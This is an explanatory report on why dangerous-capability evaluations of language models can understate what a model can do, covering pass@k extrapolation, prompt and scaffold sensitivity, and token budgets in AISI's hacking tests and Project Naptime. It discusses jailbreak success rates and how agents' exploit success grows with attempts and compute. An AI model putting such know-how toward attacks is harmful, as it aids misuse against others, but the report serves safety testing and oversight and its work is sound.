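Attackers may make many more attempts than testers can, so researchers have tried to predict success rates at high attempt counts from those at lower counts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) started much of this work by making up to 10,000 attempts per problem with models that are now old. On one set of competitive programming problems, a small model's score rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, a larger model's score rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system of the time scored 43%.

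For many of the curves, the logarithm of the share of problems solved in k attempts was approximately a·k^b, where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The fit was poor for some curves, particularly on a set of formal mathematics problems. One family of models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, so there was no curve to fit.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over tasks can shrink much more slowly because a few very hard tasks stay unsolved long after the rest. For example, if success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99.

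The shape of the curve at large k therefore depends on how many tasks have success rates very close to zero. When a set has no such tasks, the pattern does not hold. Jailbreaks of one small Llama model succeeded on every harmful prompt within the allowed number of attempts, and the success rate rose faster than the formula predicts.

Short tests reveal very little about these near-zero rates. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate on each of 25 tasks and a 0.1% rate on each of another 25. After 20 attempts per task, it will have solved about 45% of the 50 tasks. A model that could never solve the second 25 would have solved about 44%, a difference too small to detect with a test of this size. After 1,000 attempts per task, the first model would have solved about 82% and the second 50%.

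Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual practice of fitting a straight line to the early points of a pass@k curve on logarithmic axes. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also follow a different trend from the later part. They instead assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, whose shape is set by two parameters. They fit these parameters to the number of successes on each task and calculate pass@k from the result.

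Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts. They also recommend making more attempts at the tasks a model has solved least often so far, since the difference between a 25% and a 75% success rate hardly affects pass@1,000. A developer that did this would need to publish the number of attempts for each task, because "20 attempts per task" would be only an average.

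Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a limit on what any such method can learn from the data alone. With n attempts per task, the success counts determine pass@k for every k up to n. For larger k, except in special cases, different sets of success rates fit the same counts perfectly but give different values of pass@k. Testing more tasks doesn't help, since it only makes the counts more precise. The only remedy is more attempts per task.

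They then used the data that Brown and colleagues had released to measure the size of the uncertainty. They calculated what testers could have concluded about pass@1,000 from only 16 attempts per task, even with unlimited tasks of the same kind. The table converts their failure rates into success rates. MATH and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and CodeContests contains programming problems.

| Test and model | Solved within 16 attempts | Possible range for 1,000 attempts | Estimate from 10,000 attempts |
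|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, smaller Llama 3 | 67% | 83% to 99.9% | 93% |
| MATH, larger Llama 3 | 81% | 92% to over 99.9% | 97% |
| GSM8K, larger Llama 3 | 99.2% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, larger Llama 3 | 16% | 22% to 50% | 29% |

The CodeContests result is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities, because developers usually cite low scores as evidence of safety. A score of 16% after 16 attempts was compatible with a score anywhere from 22% to 50% after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per task, all four ranges were at most 0.2 percentage points wide. Real tests have a limited number of tasks, so their ranges would be wider.

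Singh and Singh also give a cruder bound that a reader can calculate from a single published number. If a share u of tasks remains unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after k attempts lies between u^(k/n) and u. For example, if a model solves 3 of 50 hacking tasks within 20 attempts each, u is 94%. Ignoring sampling noise, between 54% and 94% of tasks would remain unsolved after 200 attempts, so the model's score could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

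Forecasts can still be useful, but they depend on assumptions about the hardest tasks. Singh and Singh fitted the beta method to 64 attempts per task and found that it predicted too few solved tasks in three of the four cases. On CodeContests, it predicted that the model would solve about 28% of the problems within 1,000 attempts, compared with an estimate of 32% from the full data. (The 32% estimate is higher than the one in the table because it gives tasks with no successes in 10,000 attempts a small success rate instead of zero.) An error of four percentage points may be tolerable, but underprediction makes a model look safer than it is. Singh and Singh recommend that testers report direct estimates, possible ranges and model-based forecasts separately.

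Success counts also treat every failure alike, although some failures may be near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) avoids this by calculating the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer, even if the model never gave it. The paper calculates this probability for many requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, then uses the ten highest values to predict the highest that would appear among far more requests. When it extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

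A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. It also suits short answers better than long hacking tasks, because a model might complete those tasks in many different ways. Still, developers can access these probabilities and could publish them without revealing the requests.

### What pass@k takes for granted

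Pass@k treats attempts as independent, so it doesn't account for learning from earlier failures. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which a model repairs its code after reading an error message or an attacker adapts a jailbreak to earlier refusals. Real attackers learn from failure, so pass@200 probably underestimates what a persistent person could achieve in 200 attempts. Attempts may also fail for a shared reason. If the model's command line was broken throughout the test, 20 failures are hardly more informative than one.

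The amount of work in one attempt can also vary greatly between tests. On a question-and-answer test, an attempt is a single answer, whereas in the software tests by Brown and colleagues it was a whole session in which the model read and edited files over many turns. A hacking agent might try dozens of exploits in one session and learn from each, so twenty such sessions are far more thorough than twenty answers to a question.

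Pass@k also applies to only one configuration. A change to the prompt, the time limit or the grading changes the success rate on each task, so attempts under the old configuration may reveal little about the new one. An attempt count is especially hard to interpret without the temperature. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied answers make it more likely that at least one is right. A developer that chose its temperature for single attempts and then made 100 would get less out of the model than it could. At a temperature of zero, repeated attempts may be nearly identical, although the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that some variation remains for technical reasons.

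Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, even if the user could not have told which one. One of Chen and colleagues' models solved 37.7% of programming problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts and tests to identify a correct program, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose one of the 100 programs without running the tests, by taking the one whose tokens the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

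More attempts can widen the gap between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often that answer is selected. Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of MATH problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best automatic method of choosing an answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit has worked, so pass@20 on hacking tasks may be close to what a hacker could achieve with 20 attempts. A novice with 20 protocols for growing a virus, of which one is correct, might need months in a laboratory to find out which, so pass@20 overstates what the novice could achieve. This error is reasonable when the aim is to rule out danger, because it makes a low pass@20 stronger evidence of safety.

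Grading errors also matter more with repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, a model that can't solve any of the tasks will appear to solve 18% of them within 20 attempts. Graders can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues checked 122 programming problems and found 35 for which the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. On GSM8K, the larger Llama model solved every problem but one within 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. A pass@k curve may therefore level off because of grading errors, even if the model could solve the remaining problems.

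### Counting configurations as well as attempts

An attempt count may not show whether testers repeated one configuration or tried several. Suppose a developer has five candidate prompts for a task. One gives the model a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and the other four give it none. Twenty attempts with one of the bad prompts will all fail, as would twenty thousand. Four attempts with each of the five prompts, also twenty in total, have a 76% chance of producing at least one success. The developer could truthfully report "20 attempts per task" in either case.

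Testers often combine repeated sampling with changes to prompts or settings. When Chen and colleagues tested models from another group, they made repeated attempts at two or three temperatures and reported the best result. The hypothetical developer in STREAM's example text also combined repeated answers with new prompts. A reader who knows only the total number of answers can't tell how much of the result came from chance successes over repeated attempts and how much came from the testers' search for better prompts or settings.

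*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to report such a search. The paper was about the settings researchers choose when they train a model, but its method would also work for prompts and scaffolds. Researchers publish the best score they would expect after trying one configuration, two configurations and so on, up to the number they tried, instead of only the best score they found. Pass@k is the same calculation for results that can only be 0 or 1.

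The formula for the expected best score needs only the list of scores. Let V be the score of a randomly chosen configuration. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)^n. The probability that the best score is exactly v is therefore P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n. The expected best score is the sum of each possible score times its probability of being the best.

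Suppose a developer tries five configurations, which score 4%, 6%, 6%, 10% and 24%. The first row of results below is based on probabilities estimated from these scores.

| Configurations tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, original formula | 10.0% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 17.7% | 19.1% |
| Expected best, unbiased version | 10.0% | 14.4% | 18.0% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

Like the shortcut for pass@k, the original formula allows the same configuration to be picked twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that its estimates tend to be too low and derived an unbiased alternative. The second row comes from picking without repeats, which removes the bias.

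In reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. The unbiased estimator seems preferable for judging elicitation, however. In the example, the original formula's curve is already flattening, as if the search were nearly complete. The unbiased curve is still climbing by almost three points per configuration, so a sixth configuration might well have done better.

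If the five scores had been 20%, 22%, 23%, 24% and 24%, the best would still have been 24%, but the unbiased curve would have risen only from 22.6% to 24%. Readers would have some reason to think that more configurations of the same kind wouldn't help much. They would learn nothing about other kinds of configuration, and *Show Your Work* makes no claim about what would happen with more trials than researchers ran.

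The method also assumes that testers choose configurations at random from a stated range. In elicitation, testers usually decide what to change by looking at what went wrong. *Show Your Work* describes this kind of manual search as the least reproducible, because different people make different decisions. A developer that searched by hand could instead list its scores in the order it tried the configurations, which would show whether the last few changes were still improving the results.

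Some of the rise in any such curve is luck. If 50 configurations all had a true success rate of 10% and the developer ran each once on the same 50 tasks, the best would score about 20% by chance. This is one reason to rerun the chosen configuration on tasks outside the search. If the developer reports both scores, readers can see how much of the improvement was real.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much searching a published score took by running their own search. *Show Your Work* reports a random search for a well-known question-answering model whose creators had not described their own search. The expected best score matched the published one after about 55 trials, or 18 days of computing on one graphics processor. Outsiders could do something similar for elicitation if they had access to the same model and tasks. A search that easily beat the developer's score would be direct evidence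 of under-elicitation.

Researchers have often left out the number of configurations they tried, even though it is a small detail to publish. In a random sample of 50 language-processing papers from 2018, *Show Your Work* found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings but only 10% gave the number of trials. The invented disclosure omits both the settings and the number of trials.

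## What do budgets for tokens, computing and staff time show?

Readers can't tell from an attempt count how much work the model could do in each attempt. The invented disclosure gives a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt, which is more detail than most developers publish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how 61 sources, including model reports, papers and leaderboards, had run five well-known benchmarks. It found no token budget in 42 of the sources, no time limit in 47 and no cost limit in 57.

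### What counts as a token

Testers count tokens in different ways, and for agents the totals can differ greatly. In each turn, an agent rereads the record of its work so far, then writes some reasoning and a command. Suppose every turn adds 400 tokens to the record. If the tester counts everything the model reads and writes, a budget of 2 million tokens runs out after about 100 turns, when the record is only 40,000 tokens long. If the tester counts only new text, the same budget lasts 5,000 turns.

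Real agents show roughly this pattern. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that 50 turns used about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns used about 16 million, so five times as many turns used about 34 times as many tokens.

Researchers have not settled on one way to count tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) counts only reasoning and answers. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts everything, including cached text, which a server has stored from earlier turns and can reread with little computation. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts a token of cached text as a tenth of a token of fresh input, and a token the model writes as two tokens of fresh input. A reader who doesn't know the developer's method can't compare the 2 million tokens in the invented disclosure with anyone else's budget.

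The counting method matters less for the shape of a capability curve, which plots measured performance against the resources allowed. In long runs, the scaffold has to keep the record below a fixed size. Once the record reaches that limit, the token totals with and without cached text grow in proportion, as *When Agents Slow Down* points out. Switching between the totals then moves the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis but doesn't change its shape, so readers can still see whether it is rising.

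### The March 2026 hacking tests

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments by AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Each ran some of its private hacking tasks with a much larger budget than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used scaffolds that condensed earlier work so that the model could keep going. They compared models released in November 2025 with older ones.

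The larger budgets raised success rates for both groups, but more for the newer models, which could make use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for stronger safeguards.

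AISI acknowledges that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and that it made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely. The tests also covered only hacking. But AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same trend in a different kind of test, in which seven models tried to carry out long attacks on two simulated networks. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

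### The wider sweep

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then extended the work to other subjects. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added existing data from two hacking tests. They used one simple scaffold with large budgets, automatic summaries of earlier work, and up to 999 submissions per attempt. Each model made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether its submissions were correct, and five without.

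The table gives the average gain from raising the usual published budget to AISI's cap. Where published budgets vary, it starts from the largest.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
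| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the research, reports an improvement of about 25% on these benchmarks when starting from a smaller budget of 1 million tokens and increasing it to 10 million.

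On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues add that the flat curves could also come from an unsuitable scaffold or the limits of the automatic grader.

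A budget of 2 million tokens would therefore be very generous for written medical questions and probably much too small for hacking. Readers of the invented disclosure can interpret its budget because they know what kind of tasks the model attempted, but if a developer gave one budget for a whole suite of tests, readers wouldn't know whether it was generous or too small.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

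A task that takes a person longer usually has more steps, and an agent uses tokens on every step. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed at each task, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks of its own. The tokens required rose roughly in proportion to the human time. Very approximately, a one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. Because the pattern holds even for the successful run with the fewest tokens, AISI concludes that the tasks themselves require these tokens and that wasteful runs are not the main explanation.

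A model with a fixed token budget gets a full attempt at short tasks but runs out of tokens on long ones. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The cap also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given probability. AISI estimates that the leading models' horizon for an 80% chance of success on its hacking tasks rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The larger budget also makes progress look faster, with the trend in horizons about 60% steeper among models released over the previous year.

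A 14-hour horizon may be an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. In the same tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens, so long tasks do not always need huge budgets, at least for the strongest models.

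The invented disclosure sets a cap of slightly under 2.5 million tokens. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that with 2 million tokens, two leading models from February 2026 had a 50% chance of completing hacking tasks that take experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If many of the disclosure's 50 tasks would take an expert a full day, failures on them are weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Readers could better judge how much the cap mattered if they knew how long the tasks take experts and how many tokens the successful attempts used.

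### Has the curve levelled off?

A developer can draw a capability curve without running extra tests. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran security agents up to one high spending limit and calculated the success rate at every lower limit from the same runs. Those agents didn't know their budgets. An agent that can check how many tokens remain, like those in *Agent in a Bottle*, might work differently under a smaller cap, so the lower part of its curve is only approximate.

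McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a curve has levelled off by comparing the score at the token cap with the score at half the cap. They count the curve as level if it is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over that last doubling. By this measure, all ten models they examined on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, 25 times the cap in the invented disclosure.

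The measure is sensitive to chance. In the invented disclosure, 0.3 percentage points is three successes out of 1,000 attempts, so the verdict could depend on whether three or four attempts happened to succeed between 1 million and 2 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues drew each of their FrontierMath curves from 60 attempts, and a single late success was enough to make a curve count as rising. Reporting the number of late successes is more informative than saying that performance "plateaued".

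The reasons attempts ended are also useful. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attempts failed, but only 20 of those ran out of tokens. A higher cap could then raise that configuration's success rate from 10% to at most 12%, because the other 880 ended for other reasons. If 500 had run out, the rate could rise to as much as 60%. When models received feedback in AISI's tests, about 39% of failed attempts on TerminalBench used up the budget, compared with 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other failures on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. More tokens alone would not have helped in those cases, though a better prompt or scaffold might have.

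A curve that is flat at a low score may therefore reflect a weak model, a turn limit, or a scaffold that lets the model repeat steps without making progress. A curve that is still rising is easier to interpret, because it shows that the test stopped too early to find the model's limit.

How far a rising curve will go is less certain. If the model succeeded in 4% of attempts at 1 million tokens and 6% at 2 million, AISI's rule that each doubling adds the same amount would predict about 15% at 50 million. But that prediction takes a trend measured over one doubling and extends it over nearly five more. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens among models from every release period, though that number was generally higher for later periods. The analysis pooled results from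 different models, often on short academic questions, so it is weaker evidence about hacking agents than AISI's tests. It is still a good reason not to assume that a curve will rise indefinitely.

### One long attempt or many short ones

The invented disclosure allows 20 attempts of 2 million tokens each, or 40 million tokens per task. That total is more than the 30 million at which models first completed The Last Ones, but no single attempt can use more than 2 million. An attacker with the same total could use it all on one attempt. Researchers call one long attempt "serial" use of computing power and many separate attempts "parallel" use.

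McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones by dividing the same number of tokens among the ten and calculating pass@10. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average share of questions solved from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with a long one. Short attempts also need enough tokens to make progress, and on TerminalBench, splitting the budget helped only when the total reached between 5 million and 10 million tokens.

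Splitting the budget into several attempts helped most on HealthBench, where it raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, while longer attempts hardly helped. For this comparison, the researchers counted any answer above a set score as a success. A developer could have shown a flat curve for longer attempts on this test and truthfully said that more tokens made no difference, even though more attempts helped considerably. As with any pass@k figure, though, a user would need some way to recognise the best answer.

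Scaffolds can also waste tokens. One that feeds the model pages of irrelevant program output on every turn may use up a large budget on very little work. If a scaffold can't summarise the record of an attempt, the attempt may end when that record outgrows the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once, even if much of the budget is left. Failure under one scaffold is hard to interpret. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an OpenAI coding model could carry out many individual hacking techniques but struggled to combine them into a long attack. Irregular concluded that finding the model's upper limit might take other scaffolds and elicitation strategies.

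### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" to tell testers how large a budget is enough. Testers would raise the budget until the model's reach stops growing. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, which excludes tasks solved only once by luck. AISI also plans to report reach and reliability at several budgets, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too few resources.

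This would be much more useful to outsiders than a bare cap, because a developer could state that its budget exceeded the minimum and publish the curve as evidence. But the minimum would need frequent revision. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving, so a budget large enough for one model could be too small for its successor. Testers must also go beyond the minimum to confirm that they have reached it, which is expensive for the tasks that matter most.

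AISI lists three open questions: where extra computing power reliably improves performance and why, whether testers can predict results at high budgets from runs at lower budgets, and how well human completion times predict token needs outside hacking and software. A good answer to the second question would help developers most, since they could test at moderate budgets and publish a forecast with its uncertainty.

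AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool to save money on repeated attempts. The tool stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise or stable enough, and requires more data when that rate appears to be below 1%. In trials, it cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97%. Testers could spend the savings on longer attempts at the hardest tasks.

### A tester's budget and an attacker's

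AISI's hacking attempts in the March study were each capped at 50 million tokens and cost about $10 on average, and always less than $60. If the most expensive attempt used all its tokens, it cost at most $1.20 per million. At that price, the 2 billion tokens in the invented disclosure would cost about $2,400, or $48 per task, which is far less than the 400 hours of staff time would cost.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks budgets like this are much too small. Brown (2026) writes in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, that developers typically run tests for catastrophic risks on less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. The $10 million is about 4,000 times the total token bill in the invented disclosure. The comparison is fair if the developer claims that its model would not help a state, but it matters little for a threshold about lone novices.

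In hacking, money may matter more than expertise. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built over 40 exploits. Heelan predicts that how many tokens a group can process, rather than how many hackers it employs, will soon limit what it can do. AISI's finding that operators needed no special skill to benefit from larger budgets supports this. In biology, an attacker would still have to do laboratory work, and more tokens wouldn't replace much of it.

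Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If 30 of the 1,000 attempts in the invented disclosure had succeeded, the cost per success would be $80. Readers could compare this with what a successful attack would be worth. The figure is usually high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as testers pay for attempts that were never going to work. AISI suggests that the low point can help testers choose a budget. But for a group of tasks, the low point may come before the model has solved the hardest ones, and a rich attacker would keep spending beyond it.

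Budgets go out of date as prices fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis published by the research group Epoch AI in September, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Suppose a developer tested a model in September 2025 with a budget of $1,000 per task because it thought attackers would spend no more. If the cost of hacking fell at the same rate, an attacker in September 2026 could spend $1,000 to get results that cost $13,000 at the time of the test. Roodman and Bye find an even faster fall, equivalent to 75-fold a year, just after models first reach a given score. Even that is much slower than the fall Brown suggested, in which abilities costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

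The benchmarks behind the 13-fold estimate cover mathematics, science and games, so the rate for hacking could be different. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found much slower falls using other measures. Prices for the same models fell by only about 10% a year, and the cost per completed task had stopped falling because newer models used more tokens. Roodman and Bye instead track the cheapest way to get a fixed score, which is closer to what a cost-conscious attacker would look for. Much of the saving seems to come from switching to newer models. A test of one model may therefore stay relevant to that model for some time, but a developer that reuses the same token budget for its next model could be testing well below what attackers can afford by then.

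### Staff hours

Token budgets measure how much the model ran, and staff hours roughly indicate how much effort people put into improving the configuration. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used a simple scaffold and general techniques, so their curves show roughly what an attacker with money but little skill could achieve. A skilled team might get much more from the same number of tokens by building better tools or noticing why the model keeps failing.

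The number of hours can at least rule some things out. If the staff in the invented disclosure spent five minutes on the record of each attempt, they would need 83 of their 400 hours to look at all 1,000, which leaves plenty of time to fix what they found. With only 40 hours, they could not have spent even three minutes on each, so a claim that people had carefully checked every failure would not be believable. (They could have had another model read the records, and one hour of an engineer's time probably achieves more now than it did before AI agents could write scaffold code.)

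Beyond such checks, staff hours are hard to interpret. One team might spend 350 of its 400 hours getting servers to work, while another spends that time trying out 30 scaffolds. An experienced hacker might see within minutes that the model needs a particular debugging tool, which a machine learning engineer might not think of in a month. A total for the whole company may also cover several tests, as the researchers' time does in STREAM's model text.

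The hours would be more informative alongside the team's scores in chronological order. If the success rate was 4% after 100 hours, 9% after 200, and 11% after both 300 and 400, the team had apparently run out of useful ideas. If the rate was instead 4%, 4%, 5% and then 11%, the team might well have made another discovery with more time. A second team that started afresh with the same model and tasks could show whether people with different skills would have done better.

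## What do labels for prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning leave out?

Two teams could spend the same hours and tokens on the same model, both accurately report using "prompting, an agent scaffold and fine-tuning", and get very different scores. How much the missing detail matters depends on how widely scores vary among setups that fit the same label. Readers would lose little by not seeing the developer's prompt if every reasonable prompt gave about the same score, but if scores ranged from 5% to 70%, they could learn almost nothing from the label about how good the elicitation was.

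### Prompts

Older models were very sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a word like "Answer". They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with a Llama 2 model, was 76. Larger models had the same problem. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a developer that reused the prompt from its last model might have lost performance without noticing.

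Some of this sensitivity comes from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve prompts each. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to each option, a common automatic method. When another model read Gemma 2's written answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. With some prompts, the first method had understated how many questions the model could answer. To interpret a low score, a reader therefore needs to know how the developer graded the answers as well as how it worded the prompts.

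A model's average score can stay about the same across prompts even when its results on individual questions vary widely. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of answers. For 73% of the questions, the answers under all twelve prompts were either all right or all wrong, but this was true of only 52% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The researchers take these figures as evidence that prompts matter little. But the choice of prompt could still change the result on nearly half of the GPQA-Diamond questions, and an attacker can try several prompts and keep whichever works. Similarly, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that in four open models, one wording was rarely the best or the worst for every question, and more than half of the variation on individual questions came from particular pairings of wording and question. A developer that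 picks the prompt with the best average score will therefore miss some questions that its model could have answered.

Formatting seems to matter less for newer models that reason before they answer, at least on short questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could easily be chance with only 198 questions. But formatting can still matter when a test follows the older practice of putting worked examples in the prompt. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character between those examples could shift accuracy by 30 points.

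Epoch AI adds that prompts can still have a large effect on agents, and that a missing instruction may do more harm than an odd format. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, found an example while testing a scaffold called Naptime. A model had to make a program print a score that was impossible in normal use, but the prompt didn't say that this required exploiting a security flaw. When the researchers added one sentence saying so, the test score of a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts per task. A developer could have described either prompt as "task instructions" without showing whether it included that sentence.

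Developers can publish the range of scores across the prompts they tried without revealing any of the prompts. Sclar and colleagues recommend this, and their search across 320 formats with GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average. A narrow range would suggest that scores depend little on wording and format, but it would not have exposed the missing instruction if every prompt had lacked it. To catch such an omission, readers need to know whether anyone read the failed attempts and checked that the model had understood the task.

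### Project Naptime

Naptime also shows how much a scaffold can change the result of a security test. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, released in 2024, included tests of whether models could exploit memory flaws in programs, and concluded that language models were still far from doing well. Each model received the source code and had to provide a single input that would break the program, without writing out its reasoning or running anything. Glazunov and Brand's Naptime gave the models a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps, and checked proposed solutions automatically.

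The table gives average scores on the buffer overflow tests, in which a partial solution to a task earns 0.5.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

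With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo reached only 0.20 after 20 attempts. All of its successes were partial, so Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at about 0.50 with more attempts. The same model scored 0.71 on its first attempt in Naptime, so a pass@k curve for the original set-up would have badly underestimated it, however many attempts the curve covered.

The Naptime scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models can't reliably make the long series of tool calls it requires. So a scaffold that barely helped a developer's last model may still help its next one.

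In another set of tests, the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but only part of the rise came from the scaffold. Glazunov and Brand had also added software that detects memory errors more consistently, which alone doubled the score to 0.32. Some tasks also had an unintended easy solution, and removing it cut the score with Naptime from 0.76 to 0.55. With that fix, and with the same error detection and 20 attempts in both conditions, the model scored 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it. The gain is still large, but readers who saw only the rise from 0.16 to 0.76 would overestimate the scaffold's effect.

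### Scaffolds that fit the same label

The models in CyberSecEval 2 originally had no tools, so a large gap is unsurprising. Scores can also vary a lot among scaffolds that all fit the label "an agent scaffold with tools".

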